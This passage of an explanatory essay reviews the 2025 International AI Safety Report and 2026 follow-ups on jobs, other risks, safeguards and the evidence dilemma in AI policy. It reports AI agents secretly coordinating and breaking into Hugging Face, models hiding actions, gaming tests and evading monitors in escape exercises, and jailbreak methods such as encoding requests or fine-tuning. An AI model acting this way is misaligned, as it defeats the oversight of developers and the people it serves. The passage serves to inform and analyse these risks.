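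This was misalignment in the report's sense, because the agents used their abilities in ways OpenAI had not intended. It resembles the cases of goal misspecification in which a system exploits flaws in how people reward it. It also fits the reasoning behind the coffee example, since the agents sought access to another company's systems to achieve a different goal. One incident cannot establish how common such behaviour would be in other systems.

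The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, devoted its first thematic brief to the break-in. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, was capable enough to pursue it, and faced nothing in its environment that prevented it. He said all three conditions had now come together outside a laboratory. The January 2025 report had treated the environment as something that affects how much capability a system needs. Listing it as a separate condition draws attention to OpenAI's part in the incident, and the panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked.

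The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. If so, better security would not be enough. Axios reported that the investigators took a similar view.

The January 2025 report defines loss of control as a situation in which people have no clear way to regain control, so the break-in did not qualify, because people stopped it. The panel uses a broader definition that covers any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI agents will stay controllable.

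The experts' agreement in 2024 was about the systems of that time. The agents of 2026 have coordinated in secret and broken into a real company, so nobody can apply the experts' reassurance to them. The break-in does not prove the experts wrong about the earlier systems.

### Jobs and wages

One study cited in the report estimated that the AI of the time could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones, where fewer people do the mental work that AI can help with or take over. A job counts as affected whether AI replaces the worker, takes over a few tasks or makes the worker more productive, so these figures are not predictions of unemployment.

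Economists disagreed about AI's net effect on jobs and wages. Some thought widespread automation and falling wages were possible within ten years, while others expected no sudden change. Many believed new jobs and greater demand for work that AI could not do would offset some or all of the losses. In the past, automation has usually raised average wages in the long run without permanently reducing employment. AI might break this pattern because it can automate complex mental tasks in many industries at once, especially if agents learn to complete whole projects.

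The early evidence was mixed. Four months after its release, ChatGPT had reduced the number of writing jobs posted on one online platform by 2% and writers' monthly earnings there by 5.2%. Customer service workers became 14% more productive with AI. Of the firms that used AI, 27% said it had replaced some of their workers' tasks, but only 5% reported any change in employment, and more than half of those changes were increases.

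Even temporary disruption to the job market could do lasting harm. Studies of people who lost their jobs found that their wages remained 5% to 30% lower for up to 20 years, even after they found new work.

Research from 2026 suggests that young people are affected first. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment.

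These results are compatible, since an employer can hire fewer beginners without dismissing anyone. They also complicate the January 2025 report's hopeful finding that less experienced workers often gained the most from AI. The studies behind that finding measured how well people worked with AI, not whether employers would hire them. Still, occupations exposed to AI may have changed for other reasons, and the report had warned that AI's effects are hard to separate from those of other changes in the economy.

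### The other nine risks

For several of the remaining risks, researchers knew more about what AI could do than about how much harm resulted. AI could produce persuasive political messages cheaply, for instance, but some experts thought the main obstacle for propagandists was reaching a large audience. If they were right, better fake content would make little difference.

| Risk | Finding in January 2025 | Main evidence gap |
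|---|---|---|
| Fake content | Criminals used AI-generated voices, images and videos for fraud, blackmail and abuse. In a 2019 study, 96% of deepfake videos were pornographic. | How often the harm occurs, since many victims and institutions do not report it |
| Opinion manipulation | In experiments, AI-generated messages could be as persuasive as those written by people. | Effects outside experiments: only 8 of 99 studies of fake news tried to measure its direct impact |
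| Reliability | GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, but lawyers who used it without proper checks got into professional trouble over its errors. | How well existing methods prevent such failures |
| Bias | AI systems treated people differently by race, gender, age, disability and even dialect. | How to measure bias and decide when developers have reduced it enough |
| Global research divide | Developers in the US made 56% of notable general-purpose models in 2023. Many poorer countries could not afford the compute. | Whether training programmes or new infrastructure would narrow the divide |
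| Market concentration | Three companies controlled 67% of cloud computing. A flaw in one widely used model could disrupt many industries at once. | How a failure would spread from one industry to another |
| Environment | Data centres and data transmission caused about 1% of energy-related greenhouse gas emissions. AI was responsible for a growing part of this. | How much energy general-purpose AI uses in total |
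| Privacy | AI can leak personal information from its training data or from users, and can help people infer sensitive facts about others. | How common violations are |
| Copyright | Developers trained AI on creative works while the law remained unsettled. Rights holders responded by restricting access to their data. | What data companies use, since they were disclosing less about it |

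## What the report said about managing risks, and the evidence dilemma

Developers could not rule out serious harm from any of these risks, or even estimate its probability. Some nuclear regulators, by contrast, make reactor operators calculate the chance of certain accidents and keep it below a fixed limit. The report concludes that many of the methods available at the end of 2024 for managing the risks of general-purpose AI were useful, but that none could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its output fits the data, rather than writing its behaviour line by line as they do with ordinary software. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will do in a new situation.

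### Testing

Most tests of AI models are "spot checks", the report's term for putting a model in a set of specific situations and seeing how it behaves. Evaluators may use a benchmark, which has fixed questions, or "red-teaming", in which specialists attack the model to find its weaknesses. They may also run an "uplift study", which compares how well people do a task with and without AI.

A spot check reveals little about how a model behaves in situations the check didn't cover. OpenAI and outside specialists tested o1 before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within days. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a benchmark score, and the questions may have been in the model's training data. Some companies gave outside evaluators only a few days with a new model, and many evaluators could see only its inputs and outputs. To measure a dangerous ability, evaluators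 also need a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

Testing has since become harder. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model could therefore pass every spot check and still behave badly in use.

### Training models to behave safely

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually refine it with human feedback. People rate its answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. This rewards whatever people approve of, including mistakes they fail to notice, as in the study of AI-written summaries. Some researchers hoped to help the raters by having a model debate itself in front of them. Debates helped people find the right answers to hard questions, but training models through debate had worked only on a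 simple reading task.

In adversarial training, developers collect inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to handle them properly. The model learns to resist those attacks but often remains vulnerable to new ones, because there are far too many possible inputs for developers to try them all. "Jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards, had succeeded by putting a harmful request in code, in Swahili or inside a programming exercise. Further training on only ten harmful examples could also undo GPT-3.5's safeguards. "Unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, often only suppressed it.

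Jailbreaks have become harder to find. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, but they still got around the safeguards of every system they tested. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that searches for jailbreaks in the company's biological weapons filters. In October 2026, Anthropic judged that the system had met a goal the company had set for itself, which was to match or beat the hundreds of outsiders who look for such flaws for rewards.

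### Looking inside models

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. They have identified patterns of activity that correspond to particular people and places, or to abstract ideas such as an error in computer code. A developer might use these patterns to find and correct dangerous behaviour, but in 2024 such corrections worked only for narrow kinds of behaviour and usually had side effects. The research also helped attackers by showing that language models represent the refusal of harmful requests in a simple way that is easy to exploit.

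Two leading teams have since moved away from trying to explain models completely. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's team now favours research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's workings in full, but have had more success translating its internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses tools that do this in its monitoring, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

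### Monitoring, filters and hardware

Developers can also put safeguards around a finished model. Filters block dangerous requests and answers, and monitors look for unusual behaviour. A person can approve each important action, but this is too slow for a chatbot with millions of users, and people tend to trust automated systems too much. Watermarks are hidden patterns that make AI-generated content almost perfectly detectable until someone alters the content to remove them.

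Moderately skilled users could often get past any one of these safeguards, so the report favours "defence in depth", which means using several independent layers. As a hypothetical example, three independent filters that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a thousand. But if the filters share a weakness, a single trick may defeat all three.

Since reasoning models arrived, developers have also been able to monitor a model's written chain of thought, but this method is becoming somewhat less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

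In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at AISI used interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit groups to examine how oversight might weaken. By December, AISI had measured some of this weakening in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Models had become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. AISI concluded that no other method could yet fully replace visible reasoning.

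Special functions in AI chips might show when and where a company used the chips, or prove that it trained a particular model, without revealing the model. Countries could then verify an agreement on AI without relying on what companies tell them. Some chips, such as Nvidia's H100, already had part of the necessary technology, but nobody had shown that such monitoring works at scale. A well-equipped attacker might also break it and steal confidential information.

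### Protecting privacy

The cheapest way to protect privacy is to remove personal details from the training data, although some are always missed. "Differential privacy" adds a measured amount of random noise during training, which limits what the model can learn about any one person. The noise also makes the model less accurate, and the method is hard to apply to large models. Small models can run on a user's phone, so personal data can stay there. The largest models need a data centre, and the strongest forms of encryption were still too costly to use with them.

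### Open-weight models and marginal risk

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a flaw for every user at once. If it releases the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and train the model for a harmful purpose. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of 2024, fit on a USB stick. Websites can delete the copies they host, but copies on private computers remain.

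Open release also has large benefits. Google's Gemini cost an estimated $191 million in compute to train, more than most universities and small companies could afford. But they can adapt an open-weight model to a minority language, for example, or look for flaws that the developer missed.

By January 2025, experts broadly agreed that an open release should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what closed models, internet search and other existing tools already make possible. Marginal risk depends on the type of harm. Chatbots from 2023 did not significantly raise the risk of biological attacks, but open image generators such as Stable Diffusion greatly increased the production of sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. Most research on open models did not measure marginal risk.

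The method has a weakness that Bengio compares to boiling a frog. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. Regulators or companies therefore need to decide in advance how much total risk they will tolerate.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments rarely have strong evidence about a risk when they must decide how to respond to it. If they act early, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait, society may be unprepared or it may be too late to prevent the harm. The report calls this the evidence dilemma. Its example is students' use of general-purpose AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, well before most schools could have redesigned their exams.

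Bengio and colleagues restated the dilemma in February 2026 and added that early action can entrench ineffective measures. The UN panel's July 2026 report also restates the dilemma.

The dilemma is worse partly because companies know much more about their models than governments do, especially before release. They cite commercial secrecy and safety as reasons for sharing little. Some outsiders now have better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff members would work with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

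The other is competition. GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million to train, but answering one more question costs only a few cents, so a company that takes the lead can serve a huge market cheaply. This rewards companies for spending less time on safety tests, and much of any resulting harm would fall on people other than the developer. The evidence for this argument comes from economic theory and other industries, such as early commercial aviation, because nobody had directly studied spending on safety in the AI market. But a company that releases a dangerous product may lose its customers' trust, which is a reason for caution.

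A law that bound every company would remove the disadvantage of being careful, but it could replace stronger rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought a leaked AI bill drafted by Anthropic was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

### A worked example

The following example does not come from the report. Suppose a harm would cost society 100 and has a 10% chance of occurring. A preventive measure costs 5. It averts 80% of the harm if the government acts now, but only 20% if it waits until the risk is confirmed. A government that waits pays for the measure only if the risk turns out to be real.

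| Choice | Expected cost of the measure | Expected remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 5 | 10% of 20 = 2 | 7 |
| Wait for confirmation | 10% of 5 = 0.5 | 10% of 80 = 8 | 8.5 |
| Wait, with early warning | 10% of 5 = 0.5 | 10% of 40 = 4 | 4.5 |

Acting now is better than simply waiting, even though the measure will probably prove unnecessary. In the last row, an early warning allows late action to avert 60% of the harm, leaving 40, so waiting becomes the best choice. If the harm came from an open-weight model that nobody could recall, late action might avert nothing, and the expected loss from waiting would be 10.

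### Two partial remedies

The report describes two ways to reduce the dilemma. One is an "if-then commitment", in which a company decides in advance which safeguards it will add if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability. For instance, one company had promised extra protection against misuse once a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make weapons of mass destruction. Such a commitment aims to move from the second row of the table to the third, but it works only if the tests detect the ability in time and the safeguards are ready.

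Companies have widely adopted such commitments, and 12 published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most risk management remained voluntary, but a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of these practices into law. The commitments have also had practical effects. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models without proof of danger, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

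The second remedy is to make developers show that a model is safe before they release it. They would do this in a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. Aviation and railway companies already produce them. Developers would then gather the evidence at their own expense, before the public faces the risk. Useful models may arrive later as a result, which the worked example doesn't take into account. Regulators also need enough expertise to notice what a safety case omits.

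This remedy has advanced less. Anthropic argues for the safety of its models in published risk reports, and METR examined part of one in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

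### The critics

Some of the sharpest criticisms of this framing came from people who worked on the report. Stephen Casper, one of its writers, thinks governments can act and learn at the same time. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. Process rules might require companies to register models, report incidents or protect whistleblowers. Thin evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce reporting rules immediately, because they produce evidence. In the worked example, a reporting rule that cost 1 and provided the early warning would bring the total to 5.5, which is still less than the total for acting now.

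Casper and colleagues also warn that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. A good record can also mislead, as it did before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. When the researchers checked 15 process measures in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine. The UK and the United States had each adopted one, a national AI institute.

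Process rules reduce the dilemma but do not remove it. Incident reports provide evidence only after something has gone wrong, and company documents help only if officials can judge them. Governments must still decide when to impose substantive limits, and Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate argument for delaying such limits.

Rishi Bommasani, another of the report's writers, was more worried about acting too early. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), which Bommasani wrote with 16 others, argues that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". A version appeared in *Science* in 2025 as *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, and seven of its 20 authors had worked on the safety report. The argument is strongest for laws that would be difficult to repeal. But a high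 standard of evidence favours waiting, and if a risk develops within months, there may not be enough evidence to act on until the harm is already happening.

Casper and colleagues add that five of the 2024 article's authors did not disclose their ties to companies that regulation might affect. That is a reason to read the article critically, but it does not refute its argument.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the report, doubt that anyone can supply the probabilities. In *AI Snake Oil*, they dismiss estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". The worked example requires a more precise estimate than anyone can make for a new kind of catastrophe. Without early warning, acting now is better than waiting only if the probability of harm is above about 7.7%. With early warning, the threshold is 20%.

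The essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. It favors building resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

A government that refuses to estimate a probability still has to choose, and if it waits, it is in effect betting that the risk is low. Some harms also don't require AI to slowly transform the economy first. Students took up AI for cheating within a year, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not depend on widespread adoption. The case for resilience is stronger, because better defences are useful whether or not a particular forecast is right. The January 2025 report had noted that such defences can keep marginal risk low even as models improve, and the February 2026 edition included a separate section on resilience.
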